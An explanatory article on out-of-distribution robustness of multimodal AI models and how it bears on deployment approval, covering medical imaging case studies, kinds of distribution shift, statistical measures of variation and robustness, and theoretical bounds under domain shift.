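# Out-of-distribution robustness of multimodal AI models and its use in deployment approval

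## What out-of-distribution inputs are and why approval depends on them

Multimodal AI models take in more than one kind of input, such as images together with text, sound or sensor readings. Developers train them on large collections of examples, and the models tend to perform best on new inputs that resemble those examples. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different range or mix of inputs than the training data or another reference set the tester has specified. An input from the same range and mix is in-distribution (ID). Distribution shift is the difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use, and robustness is how well the model maintains its performance under a particular shift.

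Out-of-distribution robustness matters most in deployment approval, the decision whether to allow a model to be used in a hospital, a car or a warehouse. A regulator, the institution buying the system or its developer may make this decision. They have test results on some inputs and must judge how the model will perform on others.

### A chest X-ray model at a second hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on other Mount Sinai patients and on patients at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at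 the NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were older, with an average age of 63 compared with 47 at the NIH, and pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of their X-rays, compared with 1.2% at the NIH.

Part of the problem was that the X-rays contained signs of which hospital they came from. A second network that Zech and colleagues trained could identify the hospital from the image alone for more than 99.9% of X-rays from either place. Knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia when one hospital has nearly thirty times the rate of the other. On a test set pooled from both, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.931 on the pooled test and 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana, where those signs were no help. To check the explanation, the team built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.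 A tenfold difference in rates raised the score on the pooled test but brought no similar gain in Indiana.

The performance of commercial products also varies between hospitals. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested a product with the European CE mark at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, which used different combinations of Siemens, Samsung, GE and Fujifilm machines. At the manufacturer's default setting, the product detected 69% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) at the worst hospital and 91% at the best. Basar and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the scanners, because the patients, the share of portable X-rays and local working habits may also have differed.

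The size of the loss is hard to predict. Suleman and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies and found lower performance at outside sites in all of them. One prostate scan classifier's AUC fell only from 0.95 to 0.91. Another model, applied to older trauma patients, still caught about 85% of true cases, but the share of unaffected patients it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, trained a tuberculosis classifier whose score dropped much further, from 0.999 on held-out images from its original dataset to 0.629 on each of two outside datasets.

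The detectors from the teams of Zech, Basar and Akhtar use only images. A model that also takes text can learn hospital-specific clues from it, because hospitals write reports differently. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) warns that the image and the text can each carry signals specific to one dataset.

### Three kinds of multimodal model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces scores, labels or written answers. Models that produce scores go back largely to CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two encoders, networks that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers. A batch of N image-text pairs has N² possible pairings, and contrastive training moves the lists for the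 N true pairs closer together and those for the other N² − N pairings further apart. To classify a new image, a user writes a caption for each possible answer and picks the one whose list is closest to the image's.

This means that changing the wording changes the classifier. Akhtar and colleagues tested medical models of this kind by comparing each X-ray with two texts, one describing tuberculosis and one describing its absence. On the same images, a model called CheXficient had an AUC of 0.835 when the texts read like lines from a radiology report and 0.622 when they stated that the disease was "present" or "absent".

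VLMs that answer in words are built differently. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: an image encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form a language model can use, and the language model itself. Developers then train the system on images with questions and good answers, teaching it to give high probability to each next piece of the answer given everything before it. The output is free text, so one model can describe a photograph, read a chart or report on an X-ray. A hospital using such a model often gets a verdict with no confidence score.

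Vision-language-action (VLA) models control machines, mostly robot arms and mobile robots, though at least one also covers cars. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a model as π(A | o), where the observation o holds camera images, a language instruction and usually the robot's own joint positions, and A is a short sequence of upcoming motor commands. Developers start from a trained VLM and continue training it on demonstrations, mostly recorded while people operate robots remotely. One well-known model, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Errors can compound because each action changes what the camera sees next, so a small slip can carry the robot into a position that no demonstration contained. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

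### Kinds of distribution shift

Under the definitions in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), there is no shift when P(X, Y) = Q(X, Y), where X is the input, Y is the correct answer, and P and Q are their probabilities in training and in use. Good average performance on enough training data then carries over to use. The equality can fail in several ways.

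In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input doesn't (P(X) ≠ Q(X) while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X)). For example, a new scanner might produce greyer X-rays, but the same signs in them still indicate pneumonia.

In label shift, the answers become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same, so P(Y) ≠ Q(Y) while P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). This can make a detector's alarms much less reliable even if its error rates for patients with and without the disease stay the same. Suppose a detector flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, at every hospital. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, about 82% of the patients it flags have pneumonia. At the NIH's 1.2%, about 10% do, so a doctor who trusts its alarms there would be wrong about nine times in ten.

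In concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer, so P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X). For example, one hospital may record tuberculosis when a radiologist thinks the X-ray looks like it, while another records it only when a laboratory finds the bacterium. By Bayes' rule, label shift also changes P(Y | X), but only because the disease has become rarer or more common. People usually reserve "concept shift" for a change in what the answer means. Tamang and colleagues also count new categories as concept shift, such as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is shown a fox.

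Moving a model between hospitals tends to combine all of these. Mount Sinai and the NIH differed in patients' ages, the pneumonia rate, and the software that extracted the "correct" answers from written reports.

A model that takes two kinds of input can fail in more ways than a model that takes one. The input X consists of an image V and a text T. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Shift | In symbols | Example |
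|---|---|---|
| Image only | P(V) ≠ Q(V), P(T) = Q(T) | A new scanner, with the same request forms |
| Text only | P(V) = Q(V), P(T) ≠ Q(T) | The same scanner, with questions in another language |
| Both | P(V) ≠ Q(V), P(T) ≠ Q(T) | A hospital in another country |
| How they go together | P(V) = Q(V), P(T) = Q(T), P(V, T) ≠ Q(V, T) | Doctors used to write "suspected pneumonia" after seeing a cloudy lung and now write it for any cough |
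| Missing modality | V or T is absent | The doctor's note never reaches the model |

A change in how image and text go together is easy to overlook, because checking the images alone and the notes alone would reveal no change. Oh and colleagues count it as a form of joint shift. When they varied the images and translated the questions into languages such as Korean and Hindi, performance fell more under larger shifts, and more when both inputs shifted than when only one did.

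Accuracy can vary widely across these cases. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a VLM on a standard set of questions about photographs, and it scored 86.3% on that set. It scored 78.9% on reworded questions, 71.7% on questions picked because the usual shortcuts from question and image lead to a wrong answer, and 22.9% on photographs that users took themselves, often of poor quality. The sets also differ in difficulty, so shift does not explain all of each gap. Still, "tested out of distribution" means little unless the tester specifies the shift, which is harder when a developer keeps the training data secret.

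A modality can be missing because a sensor fails, privacy rules prevent a record from being shared, or a scan costs too much. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) formalizes this as a model trained on complete inputs that, in use, receives an empty symbol, ⊥, in place of one modality. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) reports that restoring the missing modality changed the answer for a median of up to 70.1% of inputs on some tasks, and that the models rarely predicted the change.

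All of these are natural shifts, which nobody designs to make the model fail. In a deliberate attack, someone searches for the worst input. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* that attack-style tests usually look for failures within a fixed distance of an ordinary input, with no guarantee that the result resembles anything a clinic would see. Natural shifts and attacks sometimes overlap, since a careless crop or an accidentally deleted line of text can change an input in the same way an attacker would.

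### Why an average hides the problem

Suppose a model is right on 95% of familiar inputs and 70% of unfamiliar ones. In a deployment where 2% of inputs are unfamiliar, its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 70% = 94.5%. In one where 20% are unfamiliar, the same model's accuracy is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%.

The 94.5% figure also barely reflects accuracy on unfamiliar cases. If that accuracy fell from 70% to 50%, the average would drop only to 94.1%. Even if a tester scored the unfamiliar cases separately, a test of 1,000 cases would contain only about 20 of them, so each mistake would change their score by five points. In the setting where 20% of inputs are unfamiliar, those inputs produce six of every ten errors at 70% accuracy.

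Akhtar and colleagues found a real case of this in MedSigLIP, a medical model. It had an AUC of 0.800 for telling 200 tuberculosis X-rays from 1,600 others, half from healthy people and half from people with other illnesses. The AUC was 0.953 against the healthy group but only 0.647 against the ill group, which has more in common with people who come to a clinic with a cough. In another dataset, the model did worse than chance at separating tuberculosis from pneumonia, with an AUC of 0.331, so it usually gave the pneumonia patient the higher tuberculosis score.

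### What an approver needs to know

An error rate alone doesn't measure risk, which the European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The hypothetical model above, where 20% of inputs are unfamiliar, gives six wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs for every 100 inputs overall. A hospital might accept that if each error means a patient needs a second X-ray. The same error rate is far more serious if each error sends an infectious patient home untreated or steers a car towards a pedestrian. The risk also depends heavily on whether a person checks the output before anyone acts on it.

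An approver has to judge what results on tested inputs justify believing about untested ones, given the intended use and the possible harm. Approval bodies have different rules for this, but some difficulties come up under all of them. One is that a product usually ships with a fixed threshold for raising an alarm, which may not work as well on new data. When Akhtar and colleagues set thresholds to catch 95% of tuberculosis cases in one dataset and applied them unchanged to others, that detection rate held in four of sixteen trials. Another difficulty is that there is often little evidence. Xian and colleagues looked at more than 50 biomedical models and found no robustness assessment for about 31% of them, and tests on data from outside sites for only about 10%.

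Test results for a similar model are a weak substitute for testing the model itself, because a hospital can infer rather little from them about where its own model will get worse. In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared VLMs' answers on X-rays from three institutions with each institution's own labels, which are not always clinically correct. For the two main models, false-alarm rates differed significantly in 23 of 36 comparisons between institutions, and missed-finding rates in 24 of 36. The two models saw identical images but shared only about a third of these significant differences.

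## How variation in performance is measured

When a model scores 90% at one hospital and 86% at another, distribution shift is only one possible reason. The second sample may have contained harder cases by chance, or someone may have worded the question differently. Before attributing the four-point difference to the change of hospital, a tester has to know how much the score varies within a single hospital.

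### Sources of variation

| What varies | How a tester can measure it |
|---|---|
| The cases in the test | Calculate it from the spread of scores across cases |
| The model's random choices as it answers | Ask the same question several times |
| The wording of the prompt | Rephrase the question without changing the right answer |
| Image quality | Blur, recompress or re-expose the same image |
| Site or patient group | Score each one separately |
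| Training seed (the random numbers used in training) | Train the same design several times |
| Model version | Repeat the whole test after each update |

VLMs that answer in words usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same X-ray and question can get different answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", the luck of which questions ended up in the test. If A is the score, x the question and ε the randomness in the answer, then

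Var(A) = Var_x[E_ε(A)] + E_x[Var_ε(A)].

The variance of a model's benchmark score has two parts. Data noise is the spread in the model's average score from question to question, and prediction noise is the spread in its scores on a single question. Averaging repeated answers to each question reduces only prediction noise. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no amount of repetition cuts it by more than two thirds. Ten runs on the same 100 X-rays can therefore agree closely and still be a poor guide to how the model will score on another 100.

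Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, doesn't always reduce the total variance. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, a model at a temperature of zero always gives the same answer to a given question, but the total variance with one answer per question stays at 1/4. All of that variance is now data noise, which repeating the questions can't reduce.

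*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Approvers almost always care about generalized accuracy. However, its confidence interval covers only cases similar to those tested, so an interval calculated from one hospital's patients does not account for differences at another hospital.

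Studies disagree about how much prompt wording affects performance. *Brittlebench* (2026) added typos, paraphrases and padding to benchmark questions without changing the expected answer. According to the summary in *perturber* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 12%, wording explained as much as half of the variance in performance, and a single kind of change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. But in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that wording explained only 2.7% of the variance on a multiple-choice knowledge test and less than 0.5% on a safety test, where the choice of AI model to grade the answers explained 43.8%. Messing's prompts all kept the same task and answer format, which may be why wording mattered less. Testers can't assume either result holds for a new task, so they have to try several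 wordings.

A larger test doesn't fix a source of variation that the tester never varied. In simplified form, Messing's formula for the variance of an average score is

Var(average) = σ²_case / N + σ²_prompt / V + …,

where N is the number of cases and V the number of prompt wordings. Suppose that case sampling contributes a standard error of 2 points at N = 400 and that wording contributes another 2 points when V = 1. Raising N to 10,000 cuts the first figure to 0.4 points and leaves the second at 2. A tester who calculates the error from cases alone would report 0.4 when the true figure is just over 2. In Messing's safety and political-ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that counted the other sources.

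The model version matters because developers update the models they host, and each result applies to the version tested. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025), for example, gives the date of the GPT-4o version used, 13 May 2024.

### Confidence intervals

If a model gets a proportion p of n independent cases right, the standard error (SE) is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. If it gets 180 out of 200 right, p is 90%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 86% to 94%.

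This formula works badly for small tests. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has a standard error of zero, so the formula gives an interval of exactly 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

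[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

When a model succeeds on 20 out of 20 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 84% to 100%. This reflects the uncertainty in such a small sample much better than the normal approximation, which gives an interval of zero width when there are no observed failures.

A tester comparing two models on the same cases should use the difference between their scores on each case. If d is model A's score minus model B's, the standard error of the average difference is √(Var(d)/n). Suppose both models read the same 200 X-rays. Both are right on 168, only A is right on 16, only B is right on 4, and both are wrong on 12. A scores 92% and B scores 86%. The paired 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.7 to 10.3 points, so A is probably better. Treating the scores as if they came from separate samples gives an interval of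 −0.1 to 12.1 points, so the models could be equally accurate. Pairing narrows the interval because the models tend to make errors on the same cases.

Wang calculates that, on a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% would have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Comparing the models problem by problem (pairing) lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

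Pairing can also be used to compare one model's results on an original image and a blurred copy of it. Two hospitals have different patients, so their results can't be paired this way, and measuring the effect of a real change of site takes many more cases than measuring the effect of an artificial change to the image.

These formulas assume that cases are independent. Twenty images from one patient share the same anatomy and often the same scanner, and neighbouring video frames from one drive are nearly identical. If the model gets one wrong, it will probably get others wrong too. The clustered standard error in Miller's paper corrects for this:

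SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)).

Here s_ic is the score on image i from patient c, and s̄ is the overall average. The extra term multiplies the deviations from s̄ for every pair of images from the same patient. When errors cluster within patients, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

With m images per patient and a correlation ρ between scores on the same patient's images, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 1,000 images from 50 patients, 20 each, with 90% accuracy and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 10.5. They carry about as much information as 95 independent images, and the margin of error is 6 points rather than 1.9. Miller found a correction nearly as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

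Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the correction becomes unreliable when there are few clusters. This is a serious problem for tests across sites. For example, Basar and colleagues tested a product at four hospitals. A forecast for a fifth hospital rests on only four observations of how hospitals differ, no matter how many patients each hospital supplied.

When many comparisons are made, some will show significant differences by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that K models produce K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Ten models produce 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level about two would appear to differ even if all ten models were equally good. The same problem affects comparisons between sites. In Yu and colleagues' 36 comparisons of false-alarm rates, chance alone would produce about two significant differences.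 They found 23, so the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance, though a few of the differences may be due to it.

### The main measures of robustness

The simplest measure is the ID–OOD gap, which is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. Some researchers instead report the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy, as *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) does alongside effective robustness. The gap and the ratio can rank models differently. A model that falls from 90% to 72% has a gap of 18 points and keeps 80% of its accuracy. One that falls from 60% to 45% has a smaller gap, 15 points, but keeps only 75%. A model that guesses on every input has no gap, so neither measure is much use without the OOD accuracy.

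Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group that the tester has defined, or min_g acc_g. It can separate models that tie on average. Suppose two models read 1,000 X-rays from three hospitals:

| | Hospital A (600 cases) | Hospital B (300 cases) | Hospital C (100 cases) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 552 right (92%) | 264 right (88%) | 84 right (84%) | 90% | 84% |
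| Model 2 | 570 right (95%) | 270 right (90%) | 60 right (60%) | 90% | 60% |

Model 2 is more accurate than Model 1 at the two larger hospitals and much less accurate at the third. The models tie overall only because of how the cases are divided among the hospitals. If each hospital supplied a third of the cases, Model 1 would average 88% and Model 2 about 82%. At Hospital C, the Wilson intervals are 76–90% for Model 1 and 50–69% for Model 2, so 100 cases are enough to tell the models apart. With only 20 cases there, 17 and 12 correct answers would give intervals of 64–95% and 39–78%, which overlap heavily.

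The lowest score among many groups also tends to exaggerate how poorly the model performs on that group. If a model has a true accuracy of 90% at each of ten hospitals and is tested on 50 cases from each, the lowest observed score will typically be around 83% by chance. Testing the model on new cases from the apparent worst group would show whether the weakness is real.

The flip rate measures how often a model's answer changes when it shouldn't. A flip, as *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) defines it, is a change from the model's own original answer after a mild alteration such as blur or a shift in exposure. Counting flips therefore requires no correct labels. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, use two versions:

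- flip rate = altered images that get a new answer / all altered images
- image vulnerability = original images with at least one flip / all original images

If 100 X-rays have five slightly shifted copies each, and 30 of the 500 copies get a different answer from the original, the flip rate is 6%. If those 30 copies come from 17 different X-rays, the vulnerability is 17%. Wani and colleagues found nearly the same rates, 6.2% and 16.8%, when they shifted everyday images for a small vision-language model answering multiple-choice questions. The shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so average accuracy barely changed and reflected almost none of the instability. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

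Measured vulnerability rises with the number of altered copies tested, so the figure means little unless the tester reports that number. The alterations must also leave the correct answer unchanged. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that rotating a photograph can change the right answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" They found that shifting an image sideways by at most 16 pixels changed at least one answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since replaced both. A low rate of changed answers doesn't imply accuracy, because a model that always answers "no" never changes its answer. Among the models that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested, though, stable answers were more often correct, so stability can serve as a rough confidence signal for models that don't provide one.

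Calibration error measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|,

where ECE stands for expected calibration error and n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets 90 right, then gives 100 with 70% confidence and gets 50 right. The bins are off by 5 and 20 points, so the ECE is 12.5 points. A hospital that sends low-confidence cases to a radiologist depends on this number staying low after a shift, even if accuracy holds up.

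### Effective robustness and the accuracy line

Models that are more accurate on in-distribution (ID) data usually do better on shifted data too. A higher out-of-distribution (OOD) score may therefore reflect a better model overall rather than special resistance to the shift. Effective robustness is meant to remove this effect by comparing each model's OOD accuracy with the level its ID accuracy would predict.

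The prediction comes from a line fitted across many baseline models. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line through raw accuracies can't hold over the whole range. Researchers first apply the logit, logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near both ends. In the notation of Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, the predicted OOD accuracy for a model with ID accuracy x is

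β(x) = expit(w × logit(x) + b),

where expit reverses the logit and the baseline models determine w and b. Effective robustness is then acc_OOD − β(acc_ID).

Suppose the fit gives w = 1 and b = −0.8. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a predicted OOD accuracy of 64%, and one with 90% has a predicted 80%. If the first model actually scores 70% out of distribution, its effective robustness is about +6 points. If the second scores 78%, its effective robustness is about −2 points, but it is still more accurate on the shifted data. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) shows a real model that is effectively robust but has low OOD accuracy compared with others. Someone deciding whether to approve a product should care about the actual OOD accuracies, here 70% and 78%. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method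 helps.

The line fits very well for some shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller, Taori and colleagues trained and tested thousands of image classifiers and transformed their accuracies with a function very similar to the logit. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a new test set that other researchers had built using the same procedure. For 162 satellite-image models, tested on images from later years and scored on the world region where they did worst, it explained 98.4%.

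The linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy did not hold for models that look for tumours in tissue slides when they were tested on slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on these slides. A developer could have predicted almost nothing about a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. Effective robustness, which compares a model's OOD accuracy with the accuracy the trend predicts, would also have meant little. Shi and colleagues suggest using the measure only where the line fits well.

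The choice of baseline models and ID test can also change which models look more robust. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of online photographs with text. The YFCC models looked more robust when ID accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was measured on held-out YFCC images. In each case, the models that looked more robust had not been trained on the type of data used for the ID test, so their ID score was lower and their OOD score looked better than expected.

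Shi and colleagues predicted OOD accuracy from both ID tests at once, which replaces the line with a plane: β(x, y) = expit(w_x logit(x) + w_y logit(y) + b). With this baseline, the average effective robustness of CLIP models trained on another collection, LAION, fell from about +6 points to zero. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge this result but keep ImageNet as their reference. By that measure, most CLIP models are much more robust than ImageNet models, largely because of their training data, as later experiments on the origins of robustness showed. Both approaches are defensible because they address different questions. CLIP models lose less accuracy than ImageNet models when the test data shifts away from ImageNet, but that doesn't show they would lose less when it shifts away from their own training data. Shi and colleagues' method requires knowing what every model was trained on, which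 rules it out for most commercial models.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

The tissue-slide result is an example of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out in-distribution data. The developer can't distinguish these models using the in-distribution test, so which one they get depends on chance.

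Researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, 24 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images.

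D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They made ten copies that differed only in the random seed for the final stage of training, then tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller sample didn't fully explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one.

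Their evidence for a skin-condition model was weaker. Accuracy across ten copies of the model varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the extra variation for most of those types. It seemed systematic only for type IV (p = 0.03), and they call that analysis exploratory.

Underspecification differs from the shortcut in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia experiment, where recognizing the hospital improved the score on pooled data. A training process that rewards a shortcut will tend to produce models that use it every time. With underspecification, one copy of a model may do well on the new camera and another badly, and the developer can't tell which from the ordinary test. A developer who retrains an approved model and gets the same ID score has little reason to assume that the old OOD results still hold. However, a developer with labelled images from the new camera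 can test several copies and keep the best.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital may have thousands of its own X-rays but no budget for radiologists to label them. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate OOD accuracy in some such cases. It uses agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer:

Agr(h, h′) = E[1{h(x) = h′(x)}],

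where the term inside the brackets is 1 if models h and h′ agree on input x and 0 if they don't. Accuracy has the same form, with the correct answer y in place of h′(x). The difference is that a tester can measure agreement without knowing y.

The tester measures how often each pair of neural networks in a collection agrees on ID inputs and on unlabelled OOD inputs, then rescales the two agreement rates and fits a line to them across all pairs. When the points lie close to the line, its slope and intercept are nearly the same as those of the accuracy line, so the tester can use it to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its known ID accuracy. If agreement gave the same line as the example above, with w = 1 and b = −0.8, a model with 90% ID accuracy would have an estimated OOD accuracy of 80%.

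On the satellite images, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and the agreement line 0.954. Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average where agreement followed a line. Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match, and the match seems specific to neural networks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models.

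The method failed on the tissue slides from a new hospital, where a line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. It also did poorly on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. A tester could see without labels that the estimate shouldn't be trusted, because the agreement points were scattered.

The warning has limits, because agreement depends only on the inputs and the models. If the new hospital defines tuberculosis differently, the models will agree exactly as often as before while their accuracy falls. Unlabelled data can't reveal that kind of concept shift. The method also requires a collection of models, which a hospital that has bought one product won't have. For a high-stakes approval, agreement is better used to decide where to spend money on labels than to replace them.

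### What a usable robustness report states

A claim such as "robust to new hospitals" leaves out almost everything an approver would need to check it. For a hypothetical pneumonia detector, a usable report might read as follows:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1, manufacturer's default alarm threshold |
| Shift | One hospital that supplied no training data |
| Severity | 20% portable X-rays, compared with 5% in training |
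| Metric | Share of pneumonia cases detected |
| Sample size | 200 patients with pneumonia, one X-ray each |
| Result and interval | 168 detected (84%), 95% interval 78–88% |
| ID reference | 92% at the training hospital |
| Worst group | Portable X-rays: 30 of 40 detected (75%), 95% interval 60–86% |

A full report would give the false-alarm rate in the same way, since a detector that flags everyone catches every case. If patients had several X-rays each, it would also give the number of patients and cluster the standard errors by patient.

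For artificial changes, the severity line should give exact settings, such as a rotation of 30 degrees or a shift of 16 pixels. *perturber* warns that when research teams each write their own version of the same change, small differences make their robustness figures hard to compare, so its software provides 68 standard changes to text. For a VLM, the report should also include the prompts and the number of answers collected per question.

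## What theory can guarantee about performance under shift

A robustness report covers only the shifts that someone tested. For a hospital where nobody has tested the model, an approver would like a proof that the error rate can't exceed some number. Researchers have proved such limits, called bounds, but each depends on assumptions about how the new setting relates to the old one.

### The domain adaptation bound

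The classic result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a classifier h that gives yes-or-no answers, a source domain S that supplied its training data, and a target domain T where someone wants to use it. If ε is the error rate, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The first term, ε_S(h), is the error rate in the source domain, which a developer can measure on held-out data.

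The second term depends on the distance d between the two sets of inputs. Any two classifiers from the same family as h disagree at some rate in S and at some rate in T, and d is twice the largest difference between those rates over all such pairs. Measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In practice, researchers approximate d by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The estimated distance is near 0 if this classifier does no better than chance and reaches its maximum of 2 if it is always right.

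The third term, λ, is the lowest total error, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), that any single classifier h* in the family can achieve across both domains. If two hospitals define tuberculosis differently, no classifier can match both definitions, so λ is large.

The proof compares h with h*. In the target domain T, h's error is at most h*'s error plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in T than in the source domain S, where it is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the three terms of the bound.

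Nobody can measure λ without labelled cases from the target domain, because it includes an error rate on that domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those labels wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. In their own experiment, which classified product reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same for books and kitchenware. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds a term of this kind, which nobody can estimate, throughout the bounds it covers.

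The distance term can make the bound useless even when λ is zero. Zech and colleagues' second network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays. If the pneumonia classifier comes from an equally flexible family, ½d is at least 0.998, so the bound allows an error rate of almost 100% at the second hospital. The pneumonia model still did much better than guessing there. The bound is so loose because the distance includes every difference a network can detect, even those that don't affect the diagnosis.

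Estimating d from a finite sample adds another large term. For the review classifiers, with 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain and 95% confidence, this term is about 9.7, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews from each domain. Ben-David and colleagues left it out of their plots and didn't offer the results as numerical estimates of error. The plots were still informative, since classifiers trained on more distant product types made more errors.

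### Why better mathematics can't remove the assumptions

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: that the inputs are similar across the two domains, that one classifier can do well in both, and that each input keeps the same correct answer (covariate shift). It proves that if either of the first two is missing, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed without labelled target data, even when the other two assumptions hold.

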